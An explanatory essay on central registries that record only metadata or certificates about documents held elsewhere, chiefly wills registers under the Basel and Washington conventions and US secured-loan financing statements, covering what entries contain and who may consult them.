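# Central registries that record certificates or metadata without holding the underlying documents

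## What such a registry holds and what it leaves with others

Some central registries record that a document exists and who has it, sometimes together with what an authorised person has certified about it, but leave the document with its holder. This suits things that a holder has good reason not to hand over but that other people may one day need to find, such as wills, criminal records, the weights of an AI model (the learned numbers that make the model work), or the full report of a test that found something dangerous. Registries of wills, which exist because people lose track of wills, are the oldest well-documented case.

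Often a will is safe in a lawyer's office, but nobody who needs it knows it exists. The Law Commission's *Should English Wills Be Registrable?*, a July 1966 working paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes how this tends to happen. A man makes a will with a solicitor in the town where he works and leaves it there. He then retires to the seaside, and if he needs a lawyer there, he goes to a new firm. It may not occur to him to fetch the will from the old firm, or he may be embarrassed to ask. He outlives the few people he told about it. His former solicitors never hear of his death, and his estate passes as if he had made no will, or under an earlier will that he had revoked. This can happen without anyone being negligent. Solicitors who moved offices or merged with another firm were disturbed to find how many clients' wills they still had.

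The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (1972), which accompanies a treaty on the subject, describes much the same problem in Europe, where more and more people were making wills away from home or abroad. Its modest remedy is to make it possible, after a death, to find out whether the person made a will and, if so, where it is. The registry does not need the will's contents to do this.

### Who does what

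The custodian keeps the underlying document, here the will. The filer sends the registry the details for an entry, which is everything the registry stores about one document. An inquirer is anyone who asks the registry whether an entry exists or what it contains.

Suppose a woman makes her will before a notary in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands. (A Dutch notary is a lawyer with a semi-official position who is subject to strict professional discipline.) The notary is the will's custodian because he keeps it, whether or not he knows what is in it. He is also the filer, because Dutch law obliges him to report the will to the central register. Thirty years later the woman dies in Maastricht, at the other end of the country, and her son, who has never heard of the notary, consults the register. It releases information only on proof of death. A proof or event required before a registry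 can release information is called a release condition. The son then learns that there is a will, which notary has it and when his mother made it. He does not learn whether he inherits anything, because the register does not show who the heirs are or what the inheritance consists of, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Consulting the Central Register of Wills*. To find out, he has to go to the notary, who will let him see the will only if he has a right to.

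The division of roles varies. In British Columbia, Canada, a testator (the person who makes the will) can in some cases file the notice herself while a law firm stores the will. In Germany, nobody has to inquire. According to the Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, which runs the German register, civil registry offices report each death to it. If the register holds an entry for that person, the chamber notifies the custodian, who must then send the will to the probate court.

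"Central" means only that there is one place to ask. Thousands of custodians may hold the documents, and even the registry's entries can be kept in different places. Under the Council of Europe's report, a country may divide registration among district offices, or have registrars write a note on the testator's birth certificate, as long as a single national body handles requests from other countries.

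### How much the centre holds

Registries differ a good deal in how much they record. The simplest entries only identify a document and give its location. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Registration of wills* (1967) recommended that an entry give only the testator's name, the date of the will and the place where it is kept, with a marginal note if the same person later registered another. These details are metadata, or facts about the document rather than its contents. British Columbia has a registry close to this type today. The Vital Statistics Agency's *Wills registry* states that the agency keeps no copy of the will and records nothing about its contents.

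A certificate is a signed statement by an authorised person that a document exists or meets stated requirements. The best worked-out example for wills is in the *Convention providing a Uniform Law on the Form of an International Will* (1973), usually known as the Washington Convention, from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts uniform private law. The testator appears before two witnesses and an authorised person, typically a notary or other lawyer, and declares that the document is his will and that he knows its contents, which he need not reveal to them. He signs the will, or acknowledges a signature already there, and the others sign too. The authorised person then completes a certificate in a fixed form, confirming that these steps were followed and that he or she has checked everyone's identity. The certificate settles that the will is valid in form unless someone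 produces evidence to the contrary.

A court abroad can rely on an authorised person's statement about a will he has never read, because he vouches only for the procedure, which he saw. He does not vouch that the will is clear or that the testator owned the property it gives away.

The Washington Convention did not create a registry. Plantard's *Explanatory Report* says its drafters had planned common rules for keeping international wills but dropped them because some countries had no notaries of the continental kind and others already required deposit with a public authority. But the certificate can do much of what a registry entry does. The authorised person makes three signed originals, one to attach to the will, one to keep and one for the testator, so heirs who find the testator's copy among his papers at least know there is a will to look for. Plantard adds that the certificate contains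 all the information needed for an entry under the Council of Europe's scheme.

A registry can hold more than a certificate, either a summary of the document's contents or the full document. British Columbia has a registry that can hold full copies, the Nidus Personal Planning Registry, separate from its pointer registry. Clicklaw's public guide *I'm trying to find a will* advises searching Nidus as well, because the dead person may have registered a copy of the will there.

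The relevant designs here are the pointer and the certificate, because they leave the sensitive item with its holder. In practice, the boundary between them and a summary is not very firm. Five years after the Assembly's three-item recommendation, the Council of Europe's *Convention on the Establishment of a Scheme of Registration of Wills* (1972) also required the "nature" of the deed, along with details to identify the testator. The English working paper of 1966 went further, proposing to record the names of the executors, the people appointed to carry out the will. Recording their names is useful because they most need to hear about the will, but the names are also part of the will itself.

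Germany's stated rule is stricter. According to the Bundesnotarkammer, its register records no contents, "not even in typified form". But it does record each document's type, and the documents it covers include contracts renouncing an inheritance, so an entry of that type reveals the main thing in the contract. Dutch notaries also register so-called living wills, which deal with a person's affairs and medical care during their lifetime. KNB's *Factsheet testamenten oktober 2019* (2019), from the notaries' professional organisation, reports that 92 per cent of these covered both medical matters and property or personal ones, which suggests that somebody records what each deed is about. None of these additions looks unreasonable on its own, but each puts into the registry a little more of what was meant to stay with the custodian.

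### Registration or deposit

Since 1857, people in England had been able to deposit their wills in one central place so that the wills could be found later, but almost nobody did. Before the Second World War the court received some twenty or thirty wills a year. By 1966, according to the working paper, the number had fallen to single figures, and many solicitors did not know that the scheme existed. Official counts in Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament, are roughly consistent with this. The Principal Registry in London took in between five and twelve wills a year from 1965 to 1972, and still only 40 in 1973 and 41 in 1974.

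The working paper expressed doubt that any voluntary scheme would do better, so it compared two compulsory ones. Under one, every original will would go into a public depository. Under the other, the testator or his solicitor would send certain facts about the will to a central register and keep the will wherever they liked. The paper tentatively favoured registration, but it was a consultation document and did not state a final view.

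Cost was one of their reasons, and on their own account not a weighty one: a register would need fewer staff and less storage, but they expected the fees to be nominal either way. A related point is better. A depository is useless without an index, and the index would be very much the same thing as the register. Whoever builds the depository therefore pays for a register anyway and for a warehouse on top. (Registers are not weightless either. Kompagnie and van der Knaap (1992), in *Inventaris van het archief van het Ministerie van Justitie*, an inventory for the Dutch National Archives, put the old Dutch register at 509 metres of shelving. That is only the cards, for people who died before 1974, and there is not one will among them.)

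The other reasons concern the testator. Many people want their will at hand so they can look at it. And English law lets a testator revoke a will by destroying it, which he cannot do if the original is in a government vault. He could still make a new will, but he may not have time if he changes his mind on his deathbed.

One serious argument for deposit, however, is that nobody can suppress a will that the court already has. The people best placed to hide a will are often those who gain from its absence. García Rúa and Trezza point out in *Registro de Actos de Última Voluntad* that in Argentina a spouse and children normally open the proceedings over an estate. Even if they know of a will, they have no incentive to mention it, because without it they also receive the portion that the dead person was free to leave to others.

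Registration makes it harder to conceal a will, but it doesn't prevent someone from destroying one. A judge who consults the register learns that there was a will and who had it, even if the holder says nothing. But the entry cannot restore a will that has been burned. The testator's freedom to revoke a will by destroying it, which counts in favour of registration, also creates a problem here. If nobody can produce a registered will, the testator may have torn it up on purpose or a nephew may have taken or destroyed it, and the entry looks the same in both cases. The drafters noted that deposit has a weakness too, since a fire or an enemy bomb could destroy all the originals at once.

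The Dutch and German systems avoid much of this dilemma by separating custody from the register and having professionals handle both. A notary or a court keeps the will, out of the family's reach, and the central register holds only the entry. This gives most of the protection of a depository without storing every will in one place. The drawback for testators is that the German register does not accept entries for wills they keep at home, so those wills are as easy to overlook or destroy as they would be without a register.

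It is hard to tell from the working paper's figures how much any of this mattered in England. Over the previous fifteen years the courts had revoked an average of about 100 grants of representation (the court's authority to administer a dead person's estate) a year. Some revocations followed contested lawsuits, but most apparently happened because a will turned up after the court had acted, either where everyone had thought there was none or where the court had relied on an earlier one. The drafters called this the tip of the iceberg. They were probably right, since a will that nobody finds leads to no revocation, but the figure doesn't show how many such wills there were. The time and money spent on searching are easier to see. Solicitors spent hours looking for wills, and estates paid for advertisements in the legal press asking whether anyone had them.

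### A short history

Spain seems to have been first. Legishca's *Registro de actos de última voluntad*, an entry in a database of Spanish legislation, records a royal decree of 14 November 1885 that ordered a general register from the start of 1886. Uruguay followed in 1913 and the Netherlands in 1918. The Dutch law also made notaries report the wills they had drawn up since 1890. British Columbia opened its registry in 1945. The Council of Europe's Assembly made its recommendation in 1967, and member states signed the resulting treaty, the Basel Convention, in May 1972. It took effect in 1976, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the Establishment of a Scheme of Registration of Wills* now lists twelve ratifications. The Washington Convention, with its certificate, dates from 1973 and came into force in 1978. Germany signed the Basel Convention in 1972 but has never ratified it.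 Its present central register began operating on 1 January 2012.

The United Kingdom has not ratified it either. Parliament did pass a scheme in the *Administration of Justice Act 1982* that combined the two designs the working paper had contrasted. Public offices would store wills for anyone who wished, and would register both those wills and others for which they received a request under the Basel Convention. In April 2024 the official text of the Act still marked these sections as "prospective", meaning that no government had brought them into force. KNB's *United Kingdom, set up a Central Register of Wills* (2017) reports that the European network of wills registers urged the country that year to set up an official register, after another Law Commission consultation had found that wills in England and Wales can be hard to locate.

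## What an entry contains and who files it

The Basel Convention of 1972 is close to a specification for entries about wills. It sets out which wills must be registered, who sends the details and the minimum an entry must contain. It leaves each country to run its own register rather than creating a single international one.

### Which wills, and who reports them

Articles 4 and 5 of the Council of Europe's convention require notaries, courts and other authorised persons to register every formal will made before them. They must also register any other will formally deposited with them, meaning that they drew up a record of the deposit. Where national law permits informal deposits, a notary who agrees to keep a client's handwritten will without drawing up a record must register that will too, but the testator can object unless national law removes that right. The duty does not cover a handwritten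 will kept at home.

The duty to register leaves out wills that no professional has seen, although these are the easiest to lose. Only the testator could register such a will, and the testator will be dead by the time anyone notices the omission. Countries can add these wills to the register under Article 11, on their own terms. They can also add other deeds that affect who inherits, such as marriage contracts, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report allows them to register either the whole deed or only the part about inheritance.

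Changes to a will are registered under the same conditions as the will itself. A notary must register a revocation made before him, but nobody has to register one made in a handwritten note kept at home, and the old entry stays as it was.

Testators do not normally file entries themselves. Someone who has written her own will and wants it registered must first take it to a notary or a public authority. Countries may make exceptions for special cases, and the explanatory report gives the example of a will made in exceptional circumstances with no notary within reach. In such cases, national law settles the practical details, including whether the testator must use a registered letter and whether someone else may send the request for her.

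One advantage of filing through the notary, which the treaty's drafters did not spell out, is that he knows the deed's date and location firsthand, because he has the deed in front of him and will usually keep it. By contrast, a testator in British Columbia who files a notice about a will stored at her law firm is reporting where someone else keeps it.

Article 6 lets people have a will registered in more than one country. If the woman from Groningen in the earlier example expects to retire to Belgium, she can ask her notary to have her will registered there as well. He sends the request to the Dutch national body, which passes it to its Belgian counterpart without going through diplomatic channels, and neither country charges the other. She need not be Belgian or live in Belgium, and nobody may ask her to justify the choice. The only condition is that the will is already registered in the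 country where she made or deposited it. The will itself stays in Groningen, but her son can now find it by asking in Belgium, which matters because he might never think of asking in the Netherlands.

### One entry, field by field

Article 7 lists five items that every request must contain and every register must record. An entry for the woman in Groningen, with invented details, might look like this:

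| Item required by Article 7 | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family name and first names, with maiden name if there is one | Bakker, Hendrika Johanna, née de Wit |
| Date and place of birth | 3 March 1951, Assen |
| Address or domicile, as declared | Lindenlaan 14, Groningen |
| Nature and date of the deed | Notarial will, 12 September 1994 |
| Name and address of the notary, authority or person who received or holds it | J. Postma, notary, Kerkplein 3, Groningen |

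The registry searches by name. An entry includes the maiden name because a woman may make her will under one surname and die under another. Many people share a name, so the entry also gives the date and place of birth, which narrow the match and, unlike a name or an address, never change. If the place of birth is unknown, the country is enough.

The address is the weakest of the five. Mrs Bakker's son is asking thirty years later from the other end of the country, and she may have moved several times in between. The drafters wrote "as declared" because some countries do not use "address" as a legal term and others disagree about what "domicile" means. According to the explanatory report, the convention therefore obliges nobody to check what the testator declares. The address may still help distinguish two people with the same name and date of birth, but it has little other use.

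The date of each deed shows the order of several entries. If Mrs Bakker had also made a will in Assen in 1979, her son would know to start with the one from 1994, since a later will usually replaces an earlier one at least in part. The register also contains revocations and amendments, so he needs the nature of the deed to tell whether an entry refers to a will, but the entry doesn't show what an amendment changed.

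Finally, he gets the notary's name and address. Without them, he would know that his mother had made a will but not where to look for it.

The entry leaves out the heirs, the executors and the property, but some of its other omissions have nothing to do with privacy. Article 7 does not require the date on which the registry received the request, so an inquirer who sees only the five items cannot tell whether the notary filed in the week of the signing or years later. The entry also has no hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) or anything else that would tie it to one exact text. Registration does not establish that the will is valid either. Article 10 of the convention leaves all questions of validity to national law, so an entry can be accurate even if the will is invalid.

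These five items are a minimum. Each country may ask for more and decides how long to keep an entry and in what form. The explanatory report mentions registers that copy out the notary's request, and others that file the request form itself and keep a separate index of names. Registers of the second type also hold anything else the notary wrote on the form.

### The Washington certificate

A registry that wants more assurance than a notary's request provides could draw on the certificate that accompanies an international will. UNIDROIT's Washington Convention of 1973 includes the full form, which has fourteen numbered particulars.

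Numbers 1 to 4 give the authorised person's name, address and official capacity, the date and place, the name, address and birth details of the testator and both witnesses, and the testator's declaration about the will. Number 5 is only a linking phrase. Numbers 6 to 10 record the signatures and the identity check, and confirm that each page was signed and numbered and that the witnesses met the requirements of the local law. Number 11 has room for a statement about where the will is to be kept. The last three are the place, the date and the signature, with a seal if necessary.

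Plantard, who wrote the official commentary, explains that every certificate must reproduce the numbering so that readers who don't know the language can still find what they need. For example, a clerk in Lisbon with a certificate in Russian can look for the testator at number 3. California's *Probate Code section 6384* keeps the same fourteen numbers.

Number 11 is optional. Unless national law already specifies where wills are kept, the authorised person must ask the testator whether he wants to make a statement about safekeeping. The place goes into the certificate only if the testator expressly requests it. Plantard describes this as a compromise between making the will easy to find and respecting a testator who would rather keep its location secret. Even a completed number 11 records only where the testator intends to have the will kept, and he can move it later.

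Plantard gives several reasons for requiring three signed originals of the certificate. The testator's original reminds him that the will exists, which is useful when somebody else is storing it. The authorised person can use his to alert the heirs. Because the three are kept in different places, a change to one could be detected by comparing it with the others. The certificates also protect the will to some extent, since if someone changed its date to make it look like the most recent one, it would no longer match the date on the certificates.

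Plantard's statement that the certificate covers everything a Basel entry needs is almost right. Number 1 on the certificate identifies the person who received the deed, number 2 gives the date, and number 3 gives the testator's name, birth details and address. The heading identifies the will as an international will. The certificate lacks only a separate space for a maiden name. Basel requires the maiden name where there is one, but an authorised person can write it beside the surname.

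#### What the certificate proves

Article 12 of the uniform law annexed to the convention makes the certificate proof that a will is valid in form. Plantard calls it "a kind of proof supplied in advance". The rule matters most in countries such as the United States, where a will takes effect only after a court has checked it. There, he writes, presenting the certificate should be enough to satisfy the court. Other countries in the scheme must give a foreign certificate the same effect. They may not require an official to authenticate the signatures first, but they can investigate the authorised person's signature if they have doubts. If someone challenges the certificate, the court follows its ordinary procedure.

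The certificate covers only the will's form, not whether its terms are sensible or lawful. The drafters deliberately left the testator's capacity and the revocation of wills to national law. A certificate can therefore be correct in all fourteen particulars even though no court will carry out the will, because the testator had dementia or made a new will a year later.

Article 13 explicitly provides that a missing or defective certificate does not invalidate the will. Plantard persuasively explains that this is because the authorised person draws up the certificate alone, without the testator taking part or checking it. It would be harsh to defeat the testator's wishes because of a lawyer's mistake. The heirs lose only their convenient proof and have to show in some other way that the testator and the witnesses followed the required steps. The lawyer may have to answer to clients or to the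 profession.

A mistake in the Basel register has equally little effect on a will's validity. Voiding unregistered or uncertified wills would give everyone a strong reason to get the paperwork right, but the person harmed by a breach would seldom be the person who committed it.

The certificate contains more than a registry needs. It gives the addresses and birth details of two witnesses, who may be important in a lawsuit but don't help anyone find the will. If the testator could not sign, it also gives the reason, which is often an illness. A registry that stored a fourth copy would therefore hold medical information about some testators and personal details of every witness.

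### A list that is also a limit

The Basel Convention would not stop a country from doing that, but American law would. Section 2-1010 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model law on estates that American states can adopt, provides for a registry of international wills run by each state's secretary of state. The authorised person may choose to file information about a will, and the registry keeps it confidential until the testator dies.

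California's *Probate Code section 6389* allows the registry to receive only the testator's name, address, date and place of birth, Social Security or similar identifying number, and the place where the testator intends to have the will kept. Illinois Compiled Statutes' *International will information registration* contains the same list. Minnesota Statutes' *International Will Information Registration* (2023) has the clearest wording, with "only" introducing the list and applying to what the registry may receive, preserve and report.

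Basel's list sets the minimum an entry must contain, while this one sets the maximum. A minimum lets inquirers count on finding certain facts in every entry, but it doesn't stop a cautious lawyer from sending in the whole certificate, or a registry from adding a field to its form because the information might be useful. A maximum limits what the registry can record, whatever the filer volunteers, so a testator can know before signing the most that a leak could reveal. If officials later want another field, such as the names of the executors, they have to persuade the legislature, which makes the gradual additions seen in European registers harder.

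The American drafters did not choose their fields especially well, though. Their list omits the date of the will, which Basel requires. An heir who finds two entries for his father, one pointing to a bank in Sacramento and the other to a lawyer in Fresno, cannot tell which will is later until he has seen both. The list also omits the name of the authorised person, who supervised the signing and still has an original of the certificate. If the will is no longer where the testator meant to keep it, the authorised person is the obvious one to ask, but the registry may not record his name unless he is also the custodian. Omitting the type of will does no harm, since the registry takes only international wills.

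The list includes a Social Security number, which helps distinguish people with the same name but is also useful to a fraudster. Because the same list sets what the registry may report, a stranger with a death certificate could apparently obtain the number.

Limiting what an entry may contain does not make it useful. The California section does not require the filer to supply any particular item, so an entry with a name, a birthday and no location would comply. The obvious remedy is to use one list to set both what an entry must contain and what it may contain. The Basel items would work quite well, perhaps without the address.

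### A thin entry that anyone can read

Both will registries can keep their entries secret while the testator is alive, but a register of secured loans must be open to people who are deciding whether to lend to someone or buy from them. American law therefore puts very little information in the entry and lets anyone see it.

Suppose a hardware shop in New Hampshire borrows from a bank and offers its inventory as collateral. The bank gets a security interest, which is the right to take the inventory if the shop fails to repay. For that right to hold against the shop's other creditors, the bank normally has to file a short notice called a financing statement in a public office, while the loan agreement stays with the parties. The rules are in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that the states have enacted with much the same section numbers.

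Section 9-502, as printed in the New Hampshire General Court's *Contents of Financing Statement*, requires an ordinary notice to give the name of the debtor, the name of the secured party (the creditor) or its representative, and an indication of the collateral. Notices covering timber, fixtures and other collateral attached to land must meet extra requirements. The section does not require the loan amount, interest rate or repayment date.

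A notice does not prove that a loan exists, because the bank may file before the shop has signed any agreement. The official comments to the statute, printed in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, explain that the notice indicates only that someone "may have" a security interest, and that a searcher must ask the parties for the complete state of affairs. This vagueness is useful to business because a shop's stock changes every day, and a register that described each loan and item exactly would need constant refiling. One notice about "inventory" can cover goods the shop has not yet bought and loans nobody had in mind when the bank filed.

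#### Getting the rest from the parties

A second lender considering the shop's application for credit finds the bank's notice. It wants to know how much the shop owes and which goods the bank has a claim on. Article 9 does not require the bank to tell the second lender, because only the debtor can demand this information under section 9-210.

The second lender therefore asks the shop, and the shop sends the bank a signed request. The New York State Senate's *Request for Accounting; Request Regarding List of Collateral or Statement of Account* gives the current rules. The shop can ask for an account of what it still owes, or send its own list of the collateral or figure for the debt for the bank to approve or correct. The bank has 14 days to reply. One reply every six months is free, and the bank may charge up to $25 for each additional one. If the bank has given up its claim on the collateral,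 it must say so and name whoever took over the claim, if it knows, so that the claim can still be traced when the registry entry is out of date.

The official comment on this section, which the Maine Legislature also prints, acknowledges that other creditors and buyers may have good reasons to want details. But it says the creditor should not have to reveal the debtor's finances to a "casual inquirer or competitor". Routing the request through the debtor solves the problem without anyone having to judge who is a legitimate inquirer. A shop that wants the new loan badly enough will make the request, and the second lender can decline to lend if the shop refuses.

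This arrangement would not work for wills, since the person whose affairs are at stake is dead and cannot make the request.

Article 9 also differs from the will registries in who files. The creditor usually files the notice and has an interest in claiming too much. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* says that the older version of the law required both parties to sign the notice and give their addresses, though they could file a copy of the whole agreement instead. The revised Article 9 dropped the signatures, largely to make paperless filing easier. The debtor must still authorise the filing, and does so automatically by signing the loan agreement, but a searcher can no longer see the authorisation in the register. According to the Maine Legislature's text, an unauthorised notice gives the creditor no protection, and whoever filed it owes damages.

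#### How thin is too thin

In 2019 the Seventh Circuit, the US federal appeals court that covers Illinois, decided whether the third item, the description of the collateral, could stay outside the register. A bank had lent money to I80 Equipment, which later went bankrupt, and the bank's financing statement identified the collateral only by referring to the description in the private loan agreement. Judge Brennan's opinion in *First Midwest Bank v. Jeana K. Reinbold* (2019) presented the question as new for the court, which accepted the reference. Motsinger (2019) pointed out in *Seventh Circuit Confirms that under Illinois law, Reference in Financing Statement* that the ruling mattered beyond Illinois because other states' statutes have largely the same text.

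The court's result has some merit, since the official comments already send a searcher to the parties for the full picture, and one more question may not be much of a burden. But the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code's *PEB Commentary No. 26* (2022) disagreed. The board, which issues guidance on the code for the two bodies behind it, argued that a bare reference forces a searcher to make inquiries just to learn the most basic fact about the collateral. The searcher has no right to an answer. Even if the debtor cooperates, the reply can take two weeks, and nobody can be sure that the agreement produced is the latest version. The board cited a decision by another federal appeals court, the First Circuit, which had rejected such a reference under the older law, also in 2019. The board cannot overrule the Seventh Circuit, but it amended the official comment to match its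 view.

The board's argument seems stronger, judging by the descriptions it does allow. Under section 9-504, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Indication of Collateral*, a notice may simply state that it covers all assets. That is much less precise than a reference to a detailed schedule in an agreement, but a searcher who reads it knows at once that anything the shop owns may already be collateral. The board's other example is a notice covering all inventory supplied under a particular supply agreement. A searcher can't tell which goods those are without seeing the agreement, but someone who plans to lend only against the shop's delivery vans can tell from the word "inventory" that the vans aren't covered. With only a reference to an agreement, every searcher has to make inquiries, including those whose plans the notice doesn't affect.

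### Deciding which fields to keep

These cases support including a field in the entry if an inquirer needs it to tell whether the entry concerns the person or property in question, to reach whoever has the document, or to check whether the document received is the one the entry describes. Any other information can stay with the custodian.

By this test, an entry should include the date of a will, because without it an heir cannot tell a newly produced will from the one the notary registered. California's list omits the date, so it is too short. An entry should also include the type of collateral, since a lender needs it to identify which entries matter to him. It should leave out the size of the loan and the witnesses to a will, who are named on the certificate for anyone who needs them later. It should also leave out the names of the executors, which the English working paper of 1966 proposed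 registering. The motive was reasonable, but the notary can read the names in the will and write to the executors himself.

The test assumes that the custodian will answer. A notary has a professional duty to, and the shop will because it wants its loan. But a custodian might prefer to keep quiet or might have closed down, and then tracing can fail even with a correct address. For such cases, there is a case for adding a field that names a second person who knows about the document. For an international will, that would be the authorised person, but the American registries have no space for that person's name.

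## Who may ask, and when: secrecy against the needs of inquiry

The existence of an entry can reveal something, however few fields it has. Suppose Mrs Bakker, the testator in Groningen, has always told her children that she needs no will because the law will divide everything equally among them. If her son learned that she had just registered one, he would know that she had changed her mind and might well suspect that he would lose by it.

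But the registry exists so that people can ask about wills. If nobody could ever consult it, Mrs Bakker's will would be no easier to find than if the notary had never registered it. Sorting people by whether the registry can trust them doesn't solve the problem, because it should refuse to tell the son in 1994 but tell him thirty years later.

### Secret until death

Under Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Basel Convention, the registration of a will is secret while the testator is alive. According to the Council's explanatory report, the drafters wrote "registration" so that the secrecy would cover the existence of a will as well as its contents. After the testator's death, anyone who presents an extract of the death certificate, or other satisfactory proof of death, may obtain the five items in the entry. The registry decides whether the proof is satisfactory.

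Inquirers do not have to show any legal or other interest in the estate. The drafters gave no reason for this, but requiring proof of interest would shut out some of the people the registry was meant to help. Suppose Mrs Bakker left her piano to an old friend. His only interest in the estate comes from the will, so he cannot prove it until he has seen the will, and he cannot find the will until the registry answers him. Her son could prove his interest with a birth certificate, but he may be better off if the will is never found, and so have a reason to keep quiet about it.

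The drawback is that journalists and curious neighbours can ask too. Basel can allow this because the notary will still refuse to show them the will.

The rule depends on reliable proof of death. In its instructions for requests to foreign registers, the Bundesnotarkammer requires the German court or notary asking to know that the testator has died, which normally means having a death certificate. Doubt about whether she is still alive is not enough. The chamber accepts the professional's word without asking to see the certificate. Luxembourg, which deals with the general public, is stricter about documents. Applicants must attach a copy of the death certificate or a court ruling that confirms the death, according to *Performing a will search*, the government's guide on Guichet.lu.

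### The surviving spouse

Some countries let a couple make one will together. Under the third paragraph of Article 8, the registry must answer inquiries about a joint will as soon as one of the two has died. Some such rule is necessary, because if the husband dies first, settling his estate cannot be put off until his widow dies, perhaps decades later. But the rule also lets a stranger with the husband's death certificate learn, while the widow is still alive, that she has made a will, when she made it and where it is. If she had made a separate will, the article's first paragraph would have kept all of this secret.

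German practice offers a partial remedy. A regulation in North Rhine-Westphalia, GV. NRW.'s *Verordnung zu Mitteilungen in Nachlasssachen an die die Testamentsverzeichnisse führenden Stellen* (2008), governed the state's indexes of wills before the present central register opened. It required custodians to send a separate notice for each maker of a joint will, so officials could release the husband's entry and keep the widow's closed. But the notice also gave the type of will, so anyone who read "joint will" in the husband's entry would know that his wife had made one too. An entry that recorded only "will" would avoid this.

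The widow is likely to lose more privacy at the next stage, when a court opens the will itself. In a 2021 case from Augsburg, reproduced in the Bavarian legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2021), the court announced that it would open two additions to a joint will in full. They included provisions made by the surviving spouse, which the court could not separate from those of the spouse who had died. The appeal court in Munich explained that a court must tell everyone who has a right under a will what the will provides for them, even if the right is conditional (Gesetze Bayern, 2021). A nephew who inherits only if some later event happens may therefore learn what the will gives him while his aunt is still alive.

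The Basel rule seems defensible because it releases only the registry entry, and most of the exposure comes from putting two people's wishes into one document. Couples who want to keep the survivor's plans secret would do better to make separate wills.

### Three regimes, and two current ones

In 1966 the Law Commission reported that the Dutch register was open to inspection "by any interested party", without saying whether the testator had to be dead first. The Commission thought that English public opinion would not accept such openness, and proposed a secret register that only registry staff could search, usually in response to a letter. During the testator's life, only he could have them search for his name, for example to check that his solicitor had registered the will. The one exception was that a judge could order a search if the Court of Protection was managing his affairs because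 of a mental disorder. After his death, anyone could pay for a search.

The 1966 description does not fit the Dutch register today. Article 6 of the current Act, the *Wet op het centraal testamentenregister* (Staatsblad, 1977), originally gave everyone free information from the register, but only about people who had died. The European e-Justice Portal's *Informatie voor autoriteiten die Europese erfrechtverklaringen afgeven*, updated in March 2026, confirms that the data become available only after the testator's death. If the working paper described the older practice correctly, the Dutch have since stopped requiring applicants to have an interest and started requiring proof of death. According to Government.nl's *Viewing the Central Register of Wills*, anyone can now search online for a person who lived in the Netherlands and died there after 30 September 1994. Other requests must be made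 in writing.

Germany is more restrictive. *Auskunft aus dem Zentralen Testamentsregister* (2024), the Zentrales Testamentsregister's form for foreign inquirers, states that only courts, certain authorities and notaries may obtain information from the register, and only when they need it for their official work. While the testator is alive, they also need the testator's consent. Excluding the public does little harm because the register is automatically notified of deaths and contacts the custodians itself.

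| Regime | During the testator's life | After the testator's death |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, as described in 1966 | Any interested party, apparently | Any interested party |
| English proposal, 1966 | The testator, or a judge if the testator is incapable | Anyone who proves the death and pays |
| Basel Convention, 1972 | Secret | Anyone who proves the death |
| Netherlands now | Secret, but people can check their own data | Anyone |
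| Germany now | Courts and notaries, with the testator's consent | Courts and notaries, for their official work |

The regimes also differ on whether testators can check their own entries. The Basel text does not mention this. In the Netherlands, people who prove their identity can ask the Centraal Testamentenregister what data it holds about them, according to its privacy statement. This lets a testator find a notary's mistake while she is alive and can still have it corrected. But her family can also use this right to pressure her. A domineering son can insist that she request her entry and show him the reply. The German consent rule has the same weakness, since he can ask her to consent and draw his own conclusions if she refuses. If nobody could search during her lifetime, she could truthfully tell him that there was no way to find out, but nobody would catch the notary's mistake.

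### The lawyer who cannot find his client

Secrecy during life is hardest to apply when nobody knows whether the client is still alive. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 2007-173* (2007) presents a hypothetical case in which a lawyer drafted a will in 1973 and agreed to keep the signed original. By 2003 the lawyer is thinking of retiring. He has not heard from the client for 25 years and has tried and failed to find him. The file contains no notes of their conversations, and the lawyer barely remembers him. He wants the client to be able to get the will back, or the heirs to find it if the client has died. He considers two kinds of private company. A depository would take the will itself, while a registry would list a few facts about it in a searchable online database.

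The bar's ethics committee ruled out the depository. California's Probate Code sets out the only lawful ways for a lawyer to stop keeping a client's will. He may return it in person, mail it and get a signed receipt, or use a method he and the client agreed on. If he mails a notice to the client's last known address and the client does not collect the will within 90 days, he may transfer it to another lawyer. Once he is no longer an active member of the bar, he may give it to the clerk of the court in the county where the client last lived. A private depository is lawful only if the client agreed to it, and this lawyer has no record of that.

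The court clerk applies a rule much like Basel's to the whole document. Only the person who made the will can see it until someone produces a certified copy of the death certificate, after which the will becomes a public record.

No statute forbids the lawyer to use a registry, but doing so may conflict with his duty of confidentiality. The registry would typically ask for the client's name, the will's location, the drafting lawyer's name and often the will's date. The committee first considered attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in legal proceedings. A client's name is not normally privileged, but listing it beside a will inevitably reveals why the client went to a lawyer. The committee left open whether having made a will is itself private information.

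A lawyer's ethical duty of confidentiality, however, is broader than the privilege. It covers anything connected with the client's case, from any source, that the client would not want disclosed or that would embarrass or probably harm him. Registering a will might help the client by leading his heirs to it, or harm him, for instance by causing anxiety among people who expect to inherit. The committee found no rule that fits every case, so the lawyer must look at the file, search his memory and decide whether registration would serve the client's wishes, allowing for the decades that have passed. He must also check that the registry protects clients' interests and complies with data security law. A lawyer who registers a will without express consent "acts at his or her peril".

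The lawyer in the example has no notes or memory to consult, so he has no basis for deciding that the client would agree to registration or that it would do no harm. The committee concluded that he may not register the will.

This result is awkward because the wills that most need an entry are those of the clients a lawyer lost touch with longest ago, and he is likely to know least about those clients. He may give the whole will to another lawyer, or to the court clerk after he retires, but he may not send four facts about it to a registry. The difference makes some sense, since the law already controls what the other lawyer and the clerk may do with the will, while the registries were new commercial databases, and the committee described using one as "publication".

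But the committee did not consider a registry that releases nothing until someone proves the client's death. Such a rule should probably change the committee's answer. The heirs in its example would learn nothing from the registry during the client's life, so they would have nothing to be anxious about. The lawyer would still have to worry about leaks, and about a client who wanted the will to stay secret even after he died, but these risks are much smaller.

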